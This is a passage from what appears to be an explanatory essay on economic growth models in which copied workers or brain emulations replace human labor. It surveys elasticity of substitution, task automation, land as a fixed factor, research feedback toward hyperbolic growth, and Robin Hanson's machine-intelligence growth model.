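Past estimates of σ are more relevant to the speed limit. If copies can do every job that people do, they work with equipment much as people do, so σ between equipment and human workers is a natural starting point. But the estimates come from fairly small changes in the price of labor, and copying could make labor hundreds of times cheaper.

In the baseline economy, hiring a person for a year costs as much as renting equipment worth nine years of wages. If a copy costs a week's wage to make and wears out as fast as equipment, a year of its work costs as much as renting equipment worth a week's wage. Labor would then be 468 times cheaper relative to equipment, and at σ = 0.5, firms would use about 22 times as many workers per machine. No modern economy has seen a similar change, and the long-run trend has been in the opposite direction. American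 output per person has grown about 2 percent a year, which amounts to a roughly twentyfold rise in 150 years. If wages kept pace, labor became about twenty times more expensive relative to machines.

Even this long history does not reveal σ directly, because technology changed at the same time. Firms may use more machines per worker because wages rose or because inventors found better uses for machines. Gechert and colleagues cite a 1978 theorem showing that the data cannot identify both σ and the direction of technological change, so researchers must assume something about one to estimate the other.

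There is good reason to expect a higher σ once firms have had time to adjust. A factory built for expensive workers has few places to put cheap ones, but the next factory could be laid out for simpler machines and more manual work. The evidence partly supports this, since estimates that explicitly measure short-run responses are about 0.4 lower than long-run ones. But most studies in the collection already aim at the long run, so this gap doesn't justify adding 0.4 to the average. The studies may still miss a redesign of the whole economy, which firms would undertake only if they expected labor to stay extremely cheap.

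Customers can also shift the economy toward labor, even if no factory changes its methods. When labor becomes cheap, goods and services that need a lot of it become cheap too, and people buy more of them. Copies could also keep machines running longer. A machine that runs 40 of the 168 hours in a week could produce 4.2 times as much if crews worked around the clock, which alone exceeds the threefold gain that σ = 0.5 allows. But heavier use would wear the machine out sooner, and power plants and many chemical works already run day and night.

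But σ may fall as workers become more plentiful. The CES formula assumes that σ stays constant regardless of the number of workers per machine, an assumption economists use mainly for convenience. The first extra workers on a machine can reduce idle time, catch defects and make repairs. Once the machine runs constantly at full capacity, a thousand more workers add almost nothing. A power line can carry only so much current and a furnace can melt only so much steel, however many engineers tend them. σ could therefore be near one in today's data even if output per machine has a firm upper limit.

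The mix of equipment could also make the measured σ misleading. Today's capital stock includes software and robots that exist largely to replace people, which raises the estimates. An economy full of copied workers would rely more on equipment that labor replaces poorly, such as roads, mines and chip factories. The σ for that equipment could be lower than the average for all capital.

Because σ might change greatly along the way, the limit is easier to judge by output per dollar of equipment. To double every month, the baseline economy would need each dollar of equipment to produce about $8.40 a year, 25 times as much as it does today. Without any improvement in technology, cheap, skilled and tireless workers would have to achieve this by using equipment more intensively and choosing different kinds. Running machines longer could plausibly account for a factor of three or four where they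 now stand idle most of the week. The remaining factor of six to eight would have to come from redesigning production, and published estimates of σ provide little evidence about gains that large.

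## When some work still needs humans

Every doubling time so far is based on the assumption that copied workers can do any job a person can. To drop that assumption, economists divide production into tasks and ask which ones machines can do. Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in 1998. In the version that Aghion and colleagues use, people do each task until someone automates it, and after that a unit of capital can do what a person did. Capital here means both equipment and copied workers.

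Zeira's model combines the tasks in the Cobb–Douglas form, so α, the exponent on capital, is the combined weight of the automated tasks. Long-run growth in output per worker is still a/(1 − α), and automation raises it by increasing α. If machines took over all but a tenth of the work in the baseline economy, where a is 1.33 percent, growth per worker would rise from 2 percent to 13.3 percent. That growth would still depend on improving technology. If technology and population were constant, capital would eventually stop accumulating because the last tenth of the work would still need a fixed supply of workers, as all work did in Solow's economy.

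On this account, growth and capital's share of income should both have climbed as automation spread. Aghion and colleagues point out that both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Their own model therefore treats tasks as gross complements:

Y = A × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, and ρ is still (σ − 1)/σ, but σ now measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − β) workers. A σ below one is plausible because, for example, a delivery company can't make up for missing drivers with better bookkeeping.

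### A fixed list of human tasks

Suppose some tasks will always need people, and that they earn a share h of all income at the start. If everything else becomes free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of h^(−σ/(1 − σ)). People who lose other jobs can then move into the human-only ones. Workers earn two thirds of income in the baseline economy, so this multiplies the labor available for those tasks by (2/3)/h. The two effects together give:

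highest output = original output × (2/3) × h^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Income share of human-only tasks at the start | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.6 × | 3.2 × | 6 × |
| 10 percent | 12 × | 18 × | 67 × |
| 1 percent | 211 × | 480 × | 6,667 × |

These limits are high estimates for a constant population, because they are based on the assumption that anyone can do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them. Even so, an economy that doubled every month would reach the limit of 18 times its original output in a little over four months. With 1 percent of work left for humans, it would reach its limit in about nine months.

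Near the limit, output grows only as fast as people's work on the remaining tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that people get better at a given task by 0.5 percent a year. If the workforce also grows 1 percent a year, the baseline economy eventually grows 1.5 percent a year, half its original rate, despite having far more machines. Aghion and colleagues connect this to Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, so the slow sectors come to determine overall growth.

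The table is sensitive to σ, and nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They treat the published estimates for capital and labor as an upper bound, because those estimates partly reflect firms handing tasks over to machines. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from around 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent, even though a chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

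### Automating a constant fraction each year

The limit disappears if automation never stops. Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. The same people then concentrate on fewer tasks, so the number of workers per task grows at rate θ. There are also fewer bottlenecks left, which adds to the gain. If capital keeps up, output per worker eventually grows at a steady rate:

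growth in output per worker = θ / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.3, automating 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces the baseline economy's 2 percent growth without any other technological progress. At that rate, the share of tasks done by people halves every 50 years but never reaches zero. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, people eventually do a vanishing fraction of tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because those tasks are essential and expensive. A long history of steady growth and stable income shares is therefore compatible with extensive automation.

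Monthly doubling through this mechanism would require the list of human tasks to halve about every six weeks. Machines would also have to multiply fast enough to do all the newly automated work.

### When people stop being scarce

Korinek and Suh worked out what happens when automation runs ahead of the supply of machines. They measure capital so that one unit does the work of one person on any automated task. People stop being scarce once the automated fraction of tasks reaches:

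threshold = K / (K + L)

If the economy has enough machines to do the work of nine people for every actual person, the threshold is 90 percent of tasks automated. When machines can't do 15 percent of tasks, people are scarce, work only on those tasks and earn more than a machine does. When machines can't do 5 percent, those tasks need only half the people. The other half work alongside machines on tasks that either can do, where nobody can earn more than a machine. Competition for the human-only jobs pulls everyone's pay down to that level. This doesn't depend on σ, so it happens even if the tasks are very poor substitutes for one another.

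Wages can fall abruptly on the way to the threshold. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital per worker and σ is 0.2. Wages rise until machines can do about four fifths of the tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before automation reaches the threshold of 91 percent.

While the automated fraction of tasks exceeds the threshold, the economy grows like an AK economy. If the list of human tasks stays fixed, this phase ends when accumulating machines raise the threshold above the automated fraction. If only humans can do 1 percent of tasks, that happens once there are enough machines to do the work of 99 people for every person.

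Korinek and Suh simulated both outcomes. When machines gradually take over every task within 20 years, growth settles at 18 percent a year. Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, almost the same as the 0.48 in the copied-worker economy. Growth is much faster than that economy's 6.5 percent because households end up saving 56 percent of output instead of 24 percent. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse at first, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

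### How fast automation has gone so far

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast American private business has automated since 1950. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks humans still did.

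Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on output, inputs and income shares to split up productivity growth, meaning the growth that more capital and labor cannot account for:

productivity growth = improvement in people and other sources + capital's share × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

Productivity in private business grew 1.2 percent a year. Improvement in people and other sources contributed at most −0.1 percentage points, so nearly all of the growth came from machines improving faster than people at the tasks they did. The gap was at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

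Firms automate a task when a machine costs the same as the worker, so they gain nothing at first. They gain over the following years, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have been lost if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines and people had kept improving at the rates they actually did.

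These results rely heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Judgments about which tasks counted as automated in 1957 are hard to check, so the 87 percent is much less certain than it looks.

### Infinite software and projected growth

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if software became infinitely productive overnight. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. If an input with income share s becomes unlimited and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

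(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Infinite software raises output by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by only 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3. By the same reasoning, the gain from automating all cognitive work is also surprisingly small. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones calculates that output would rise 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labor and cognitive labor made up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2.

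But "nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because it leaves the replaced workers idle. If cognitive labor earns half of all income in the baseline economy, physical labor earns one sixth. Moving all the replaced workers into physical jobs would quadruple the labor there and raise the gain from 19 to 32 percent. If equipment could also accumulate without limit, output could eventually rise about sixfold. The 19 percent is therefore better read as an estimate of cognitive automation's immediate effect than as an upper limit.

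For longer projections, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which research is also made up of tasks. Better machines speed up research, and new ideas make more tasks worth automating. They run it at two speeds, one based on private business as a whole and one in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth at the slower speed reaches only 2.5 percent in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show slightly faster growth.

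The faster speed gives very different results, which have also changed more between versions. Growth by 2040 was close to 10 percent in the March version and is 13 percent in the newer one. In the March version, income on this path becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date mainly indicates when the model's growth becomes unrealistically fast.

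### The dispute over pace

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the newer figure is far too low, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The blog's author expects robots that can do general labor as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. The author reads Jones and Tonetti as projecting such robots in the 2040s or later, and thinks this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. The value of σ between human and automated tasks stops mattering once the bottlenecks no longer involve human labor.

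The formula for steady automation shows how large the disagreement is. Bayesian Investor takes σ = 0.2 from the later version of the paper. At that value, 30 percent annual growth per worker requires machines to take over 24 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, about 14 times the past rate that Jones and Tonetti found.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to using the past as a guide at all. Decades of data contain little about what AI developers have learned in the last few years, and AI may change parameters that the model holds fixed, such as how much research a new idea takes. Companies also have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks that hold them back, while in the model new ideas improve machines in the same way at every task. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, with their number growing with investment. These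 would be copied workers in the sense used here.

Jones's reply is mostly historical. Electricity, engines and computers each transformed the economy, yet American growth per person stayed near 2 percent throughout. Self-driving cars first completed a desert race in 2005, and developing them has taken more than 20 years since then. This record is good evidence against expecting any single invention to raise growth quickly, but weaker evidence about a machine that can learn most jobs, because none of the earlier inventions could do that. The model allows explosive growth once machines can do everything, so the dispute is about when that will happen, and data that end in 2023 can't settle it.

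### What emulations would leave over

A faithful emulation of a person could do all the mental work that person can, including the parts that are hard to describe or to train a machine to do. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert, and an emulated mathematician would do both. Once emulations became cheap enough and covered enough different skills, the automated share of cognitive work would therefore jump from its current level to nearly 100%, rather than rising task by task.

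Physical work would take longer to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of jobs likely to need people for decades include negotiating a delicate business deal and rewiring a renovated building. An emulated negotiator could start at once, but an emulated electrician would need a robot body. Until good robot bodies exist, humans will have to do the physical jobs. If those jobs account for half of labor income, or a third of all income, output in the baseline economy can only roughly triple at σ = 0.3.

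Factories can make robot bodies, though, so needing them raises the cost of a copied worker without creating a permanent shortage. Suppose half of all jobs need a body that costs two years of wages, and the emulated minds cost almost nothing. The average copy then costs about one year of wages, which is the figure used to calculate the 6.5 percent growth rate.

Laws could reserve some jobs for people even when copies do them equally well. Korinek and Suh give judges and lawmakers as examples, as well as priests, whose jobs custom might protect. They find that if society reserves enough jobs for people, labor stays scarce and wages can keep growing even after full automation becomes possible. But slowing automation to protect wages reduces output by a growing fraction, so the pressure to relax these rules would probably increase over time. A country with few such rules could also grow faster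 than its neighbors.

Some customers will prefer a person even to a more skilled emulation. They may want to watch human athletes or have a human nurse. This demand could last as long as people do, unless customers come to regard emulations as people too. How much it limits growth depends on where in the economy it arises. Bayesian Investor accepts that sports and the care of dementia patients might resist automation, but argues that building more factories requires neither.

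### When only consumer goods need people

That argument divides the economy into two sectors. In one, machines build more machines without human help. In the other, people and machines together produce what consumers buy. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray call machines' ability to reproduce themselves "self-replication" and make it a central condition in their theory of long-run automation. Such machines resemble Rebelo's "core" of capital goods, which need no fixed input.

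In the copied-worker economy, each dollar of equipment and copies produces 48 cents of output a year. If a fraction v of this stock builds more equipment and copies, and the rest helps to make consumer goods, then:

growth of the stock = 0.48v − 0.05

With v at 24 percent, the stock grows 6.5 percent a year, the same rate as when copies could do every job, even though the other sector still needs people. Output of consumer goods grows more slowly. If the number of people is constant and human work has a weight of one third in a Cobb–Douglas formula for consumer goods, output grows at two thirds of 6.5 percent, or 4.3 percent a year. Equipment and copies become steadily cheaper relative to haircuts and concerts. Human wages rise as fast as the output of consumer goods, whereas they stagnate when copies can do everything.

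If the stock of machines doubled every month, consumer goods would double about every month and a half under the same formula. If machines and human work are gross complements, the gap between the two growth rates becomes far larger. At σ = 0.5, if human work earns a third of the consumer sector's income at the start, unlimited machines can only triple the output of consumer goods. The machine sector could keep doubling long after consumption had nearly stopped growing. The measured growth rate of the whole economy would then depend mostly on the prices statisticians used to add the two sectors together.

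It is less clear why anyone would keep building the machines. Near the limit, another factory adds almost nothing to what people can consume, so households that save to consume later would have little reason to invest. Rapid growth in the machine sector would have to come from owners who wanted more machines for some other purpose, such as military power or scientific research.

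## Returns to scale: when growth is steady and when it accelerates

Machines that build more machines without human help still need space and energy. Economists call land and sunlight fixed factors because investment cannot increase their supply. Whether growth slows, holds steady or accelerates depends on how much output rises when every input that investment can increase doubles. If output less than doubles (decreasing returns), growth from accumulation alone eventually stops. If it exactly doubles (constant returns), the copied-worker economy keeps growing at 6.5 percent a year. If it more than doubles (increasing returns), growth can accelerate until the equations give infinite output at a definite date.

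### Land as the fixed factor

Suppose land joins equipment and workers in a Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = A × Z^α × W^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, Z is the combined stock of equipment and workers, and W is the fixed amount of land. The exponent α now covers everything that saving can buy, and 1 − α is the share of income that goes to landowners. This is Solow's economy with land in the place of labor, so growth stops if technology stands still. If technology improves at a rate a, the formula for long-run growth carries over too:

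g = a / (1 − α)

Long-run growth is now technology growth divided by land's share of income.

Trammell and Korinek put the income share of all natural resources below 5 percent and see no appreciable rise in it. With a share of 5 percent, technology that improves 1 percent a year makes output grow 20 percent a year. Output grows so much faster than technology because nearly all of each gain is reinvested. A 1 percent improvement raises output by 1 percent, which eventually supports 1 percent more equipment and workers, which raise output by another 0.95 percent, and so on. The series 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … adds up to 20.

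Dividing by such a small number makes the answer sensitive to small changes in that number. If land's share were 10 percent instead of 5, long-run growth would be 10 percent instead of 20. The table applies the formula to the baseline economy after its surge of copying, when each dollar of stock produces 48 cents a year. People save 24 percent of output, and technology improves 1.33 percent a year except in the last column.

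| Land's share of income | Growth at first | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually | Highest output if technology stands still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 percent | 19 percent | 40 percent | no limit | no limit |
| 5 percent | 7.5 percent | 13 percent | 19 percent | 27 percent | 8 million × |
| 10 percent | 7.2 percent | 10 percent | 12 percent | 13 percent | 1,900 × |
| 20 percent | 6.6 percent | 6.6 percent | 6.7 percent | 6.7 percent | 28 × |

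Land hardly matters in the first decades, and growth takes a very long time to reach its long-run rate. With a 5 percent land share, growth is only 19 percent after a century, because output per dollar of stock has to nearly triple before a 24 percent saving rate can support 27 percent growth. If people reinvested everything, growth would start at 42 percent and fall toward the same 27 percent. As in Solow's model, the saving rate affects the path to long-run growth but doesn't change the long-run rate.

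An economy could not plausibly grow 8 million times larger on the same land with the same technology, as the last column implies. The Cobb–Douglas form produces this result because it assumes that machines and workers substitute for land at a constant elasticity of one, however crowded the land becomes. If land and machines are gross complements, land's share of income rises toward 100 percent as machines accumulate, and output then grows only as fast as people learn to get more from each acre and each watt. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often far below one over short periods and much higher over long ones. They suspect that the resource share of income has stayed low only because technology kept saving resources.

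Physical quantities give a better idea of when the limit might bind. Trammell and Korinek report that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures leave room for energy use to grow about a thousandfold. They also calculate that built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. Without any gain in efficiency, output could therefore grow somewhat less than a hundredfold before buildings covered all of it. At 30 percent a year, a hundredfold expansion takes about 18 years.

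Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to estimate the risk of some other, unforeseen bottleneck. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early agriculture, and in that time there has been one bottleneck, slow population growth. A standard rule for extrapolating from few observations gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They settled on a lower figure, partly because a growing stock of digital workers could produce a burst of growth even if there were one. Neither number deserves much confidence, because the rule was applied to a single past event.

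Land also changes who gains from new technology. Under constant returns, better technology raises wages unless copied workers improve too quickly. Trammell and Korinek find that when the supply of land is fixed, wages stagnate even if technology makes people and machines equally more productive. The growing stock of machines and workers lowers what one more worker adds to output, offsetting the gain.

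### Constant returns and improving technology

Without a fixed factor, growth is steady only if technology does not improve. If technology improves at a constant rate, the growth rate keeps rising, as in the table's row for an economy that needs no land.

Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. A "Type II" explosion produces infinite output in finite time. Type I is the more modest prediction because it requires only that research continue at its old pace. It is also slow enough that other limits, such as land, could constrain growth before it became extreme.

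Constant returns are most plausible when an economy expands by adding people, because twice as many people with twice as many factories can consume twice as much of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu raise the objection that copying workers would multiply output for roughly the same number of human consumers. They think this makes explosive growth harder if AI does little for research. But they point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply the country's output many times without new technology.

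Trammell gave a more basic version of the objection in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. If horses were an economy's only consumer good, ten horses would count as twice the consumption of five. But a person might prefer a modern American's ordinary basket of goods to any number of horses. Growth of 6.5 percent a year from accumulation alone gives people more of the goods they already know how to make, and that could be worth much less to them than the same measured growth from new products.

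### When copies also do research

Copied workers could do both research and factory work. Romer pointed out in 1990 that ideas differ from other inputs because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the first factory's designs. Doubling machines and workers therefore doubles output even if technology stays the same. If technology doubles too, output more than doubles.

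Whether growth accelerates then depends on how hard it is to improve technology. Trammell and Korinek describe this with a research equation. If the human population is constant and research uses a fixed share of the stock Z, it is:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × Z^ξ

The constant c sets the initial pace. The exponent β, which no longer stands for a fraction of tasks, measures how much harder ideas are to find as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that the same research effort produces. The exponent ξ measures how strongly progress responds to the stock of machines and copies. It is high if machines do much of the research and if many researchers can work at once without duplicating each other's work or waiting for each other.

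Output is still A × Z^α, leaving out the fixed inputs. When saving keeps the stock roughly proportional to output, Z is proportional to A × Z^α, so:

Z is proportional to A^(1/(1−α))

Putting this into the research equation gives:

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Better technology raises output, which funds more researchers, who improve technology further. The strength of this feedback is ξ/(1 − α), and the growing difficulty of research, measured by β, works against it. If ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, growth fades unless the human population keeps growing.

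The accelerating case is hyperbolic growth. Suppose an economy grows 3 percent a year and its growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2, and because each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about 33 years.

The condition can hold even if machines do not do everything. Aghion and colleagues showed that a Type II explosion can occur with people still essential in both production and research, as long as both have the Cobb–Douglas form and machines do enough of the tasks. Trammell later corrected a faulty final step in their published proof. If tasks are gross complements, a fixed list of tasks that only people can do prevents the explosion, as it does in production.

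### Estimates of the feedback

Economists usually write λ for how strongly progress responds to the number of human researchers. If copies can do all research, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α. When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

| Inputs to production that saving can expand | α | λ/β needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
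| None that relieve a shortage of human workers | 0 | above 1 |
| Equipment, as in the original baseline | 1/3 | above 0.67 |
| Equipment and workers, with land at 20 percent | 0.8 | above 0.2 |
| Equipment and workers, with land at 5 percent | 0.95 | above 0.05 |
| Everything | 1 | any positive value |

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 0.32 for the American economy, meaning that research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. Using this figure, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth becomes hyperbolic if α, the combined returns to equipment and labor, is above 0.68. Current estimates of α are well above that, so a moderate fixed factor would not stop the acceleration once copies did all production and research.

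Automating research alone has a much weaker effect. At Bloom's value, the feedback is too weak for hyperbolic growth in either of the top two rows. With human workers as the bottleneck in production and 1 percent population growth, automated research would raise long-run technology growth only from 0.33 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Automating production therefore does more than automating research to start the acceleration. Once land is the only fixed input to production, with a 5 percent share, machines need to account for only 15 percent of research in a Cobb–Douglas research equation for growth to accelerate.

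Automated research could still bring a large temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing capacity of those chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. Faster research might then speed up the development of machines that automate production.

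Several later estimates put λ/β higher:

- Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that average ability fell as a larger part of the population went into research. Allowing for this, they estimated a ratio of about 0.6. A firm that copies its best researchers would avoid the decline.
- Computer chips doubled in efficiency about every 18 months while the number of people developing them grew only a fifth as fast. This implies a ratio of about 5, if the industry owed nothing to advances elsewhere.
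- The computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than that, which implies a ratio above 1 for software.

The figures for chips and software exceed every threshold in the table, but they apply to single industries. Chip makers have benefited from better materials, optics and software, and AI researchers from far more computing power. Leaving out these inputs makes researchers look more productive than they were. Baumol's cost disease also limits how much one fast-improving industry can raise overall growth. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and thermodynamics limits them.

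Suppose the copied-worker economy has no fixed factor, copies do all research, and λ is 1 and β is 3, which matches Bloom's ratio. Technology initially improves 1.33 percent a year, and people save 24 percent of output. Growth starts at 7.9 percent a year, reaches about 14 percent after 20 years and 42 percent after 40, and becomes infinite after about 51. Without the feedback to research, growth would be 16 percent after 40 years. Bloom's data determine only the ratio of λ to β, and halving both delays infinite growth by about ten years.

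### The same feedback in human history

The same equations describe an economy whose population grows with output, with people in place of copies. The economist Michael Kremer used this idea in 1993 to explain why growth accelerated over most of history. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Kremer's estimates suggest that ideas hardly became harder to find in that period, so each doubling of the population roughly doubled the rate of technological improvement.

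Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the growth rate of world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

Kremer also compared five regions that had lost contact with one another by about 10,000 BCE. The larger a region's population was at that time, the more advanced its technology was in 1500, with no exceptions. If the order were random, this would happen once in 120 times. But as Davidson points out, Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the pattern without any effect of population on ideas.

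The feedback from output to population ended around 1880. In the countries with the most advanced economies, fertility began to fall as incomes rose, so more output made people richer instead of increasing their number. Saving could still add equipment, but the number of researchers no longer depended on output, and growth in output per person in those countries stopped accelerating. A curve that David Roodman fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047 because it extends the old pattern after its cause has disappeared.

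Most papers on very long-run growth explain the history differently, as a structural change around the Industrial Revolution with no steady acceleration before or after it. Roodman's own model, which relies on the population feedback, gives a low probability to growth as fast as that of the Industrial Revolution. Estimates of ancient output are too uncertain to show which explanation is right. The case for acceleration with copied workers doesn't depend on the answer, because the research equation could hold in the future even if institutions or energy mattered more in the past.

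### Forecasts since 2021

Davidson argued that AI able to replace people in production and research would restore the lost feedback, with AI systems taking the place of a growing population. He defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and considered it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. He also took seriously the possibility that growth will slow. If technology has advanced mainly because the number of researchers kept growing, slower population growth will bring slower growth in incomes. In a survey Davidson cited, every economist was at least 90 percent confident that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year through 2100. The survey did not mention advanced AI or the earlier acceleration.

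Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They thought it very unlikely that research proving harder than expected would prevent explosive growth, since a growing stock of digital workers could be enough to cause it without better technology.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide the economy into sectors whose research helps the others. In their model, growth explodes if the feedback between sectors, together with the feedback from output to research spending, outweighs diminishing returns to ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of work elsewhere produces infinite output within six years. They calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI, so the six-year figure depends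 on how reliable the high estimates for software and chips are.

Forethought's earlier qualitative analysis *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* reaches a less certain conclusion about software alone. It gives about even odds that AI systems improving AI software could sustain acceleration by themselves, compared with 65 percent for the feedback through better chip designs and 80 percent for the feedback through making more chips. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, but their order fits the research equation, because making more chips is a form of accumulation and does not run into diminishing returns to ideas.

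Progress may depend on experience as well as deliberate research, as in a variant of Hanson's model. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even a huge number of virtual researchers could run short of information that only real production generates. Progress would then depend on the size of the whole economy rather than the amount of computing. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, where production data replaces research, output becomes infinite in finite time even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Data never wears out, and it both improves existing machines and automates new tasks.

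### Two models in which research cannot explode

The research equation has no limit on how fast technology can improve at a given moment. It implies that enough researchers could make a century of progress in a week. Trammell told Epoch AI that this can't be right. If a company sends more and more engineers to improve an assembly line, there is a limit to the progress they can make in five minutes, because they have to wait for experiments and for one another.

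With such a ceiling, copied researchers could raise technology growth only to the maximum. Output could still accelerate, because a constant rate of improvement under constant returns gives a Type I explosion. If research could never go faster than twice its original pace, and reached that pace at once, the copied-worker economy would be growing about 41 percent a year after 50 years. With land at a 5 percent share, growth would settle at 53 percent a year.

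The ceiling might rise with technology. Human research is slow partly because projects are divided among people who exchange information slowly. Trammell and Korinek point out that AI can be scaled up by making a system larger and more integrated instead of adding more systems, so past experience with human teams could understate the returns to automated research. This helps less with emulations, at least at first, because an emulation copies a brain of ordinary size. Running emulations faster would shorten their thinking time but not the time a drug trial takes.

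Creative destruction limits research by reducing the incentive to fund it. A company pays for an innovation because it expects to profit until a competitor produces something better. Faster innovation shortens that period, and past some point the profits no longer cover the cost. Models based on this mechanism often already treat equipment as the only input to research, so automating researchers changes nothing in them. Aghion and colleagues also describe a case in which automation slows growth. In that case, innovation takes two steps, and machines speed up only one. Rival products then arrive sooner, which discourages companies from paying people to do the other step.

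Trammell sees signs of this among AI companies, which spend heavily on models that competitors soon surpass. Creative destruction could also mean that economists have misread the past. If companies spend more of their research budgets on taking customers from one another, each research dollar adds less to output, which looks the same in the data as ideas becoming harder to find. Trammell still considers the research equation closer to the truth than the creative-destruction models. There are also ways around the incentive problem. Governments can pay for research directly, and a company that expects to own the next several innovations has less to fear from making its own products obsolete.

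### What an infinite output means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so when output in an equation reaches infinity in 51 years, at least one of the equation's assumptions must fail before then. The equation does not show which assumption fails or whether growth afterward is fast, slow or negative.

In the 51-year example, output passes 5,000 times its original level in about the 44th year, when it is growing about 60 percent a year. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the economy would by then need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Greater efficiency or power from elsewhere could postpone that point. Useful discoveries could also run out. Trammell and Korinek note that if the number of possible technologies is finite, β must eventually rise without limit, which ends the acceleration whatever the value of ξ.

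Hyperbolic growth is therefore better evidence that growth will accelerate for a time than that it will reach any particular maximum rate. In the example, output does not start doubling every month until about seven months before it becomes infinite, when it is already around a billion times its original level.

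## Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers

Robin Hanson built his growth model so that output could never become infinite. The main version assumes that all inputs together have diminishing returns and that technology improves at a fixed pace however large the economy gets. Copied workers still make growth about ten times faster. Hanson announced the first version in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The revised paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, dates from about 2001 and is probably the first formal growth model of "uploads", an older name for brain emulations. Trammell and Korinek credit it as an inspiration for their model of when robots become worth building.

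### People, computers and copied workers

Output comes from labor, ordinary computers and all other capital:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

L is labor, M is the number of ordinary computers, and K is everything else that investment can increase, including people's education and training. The exponent α now belongs to labor, whereas in the baseline economy it belonged to equipment. Labor is the sum of human workers H and copied workers U:

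L = H + U

A copied worker therefore replaces one person exactly, while an ordinary computer makes people more productive. Whatever people don't consume goes into new capital:

Y = C + change in K + P × (change in M + change in U)

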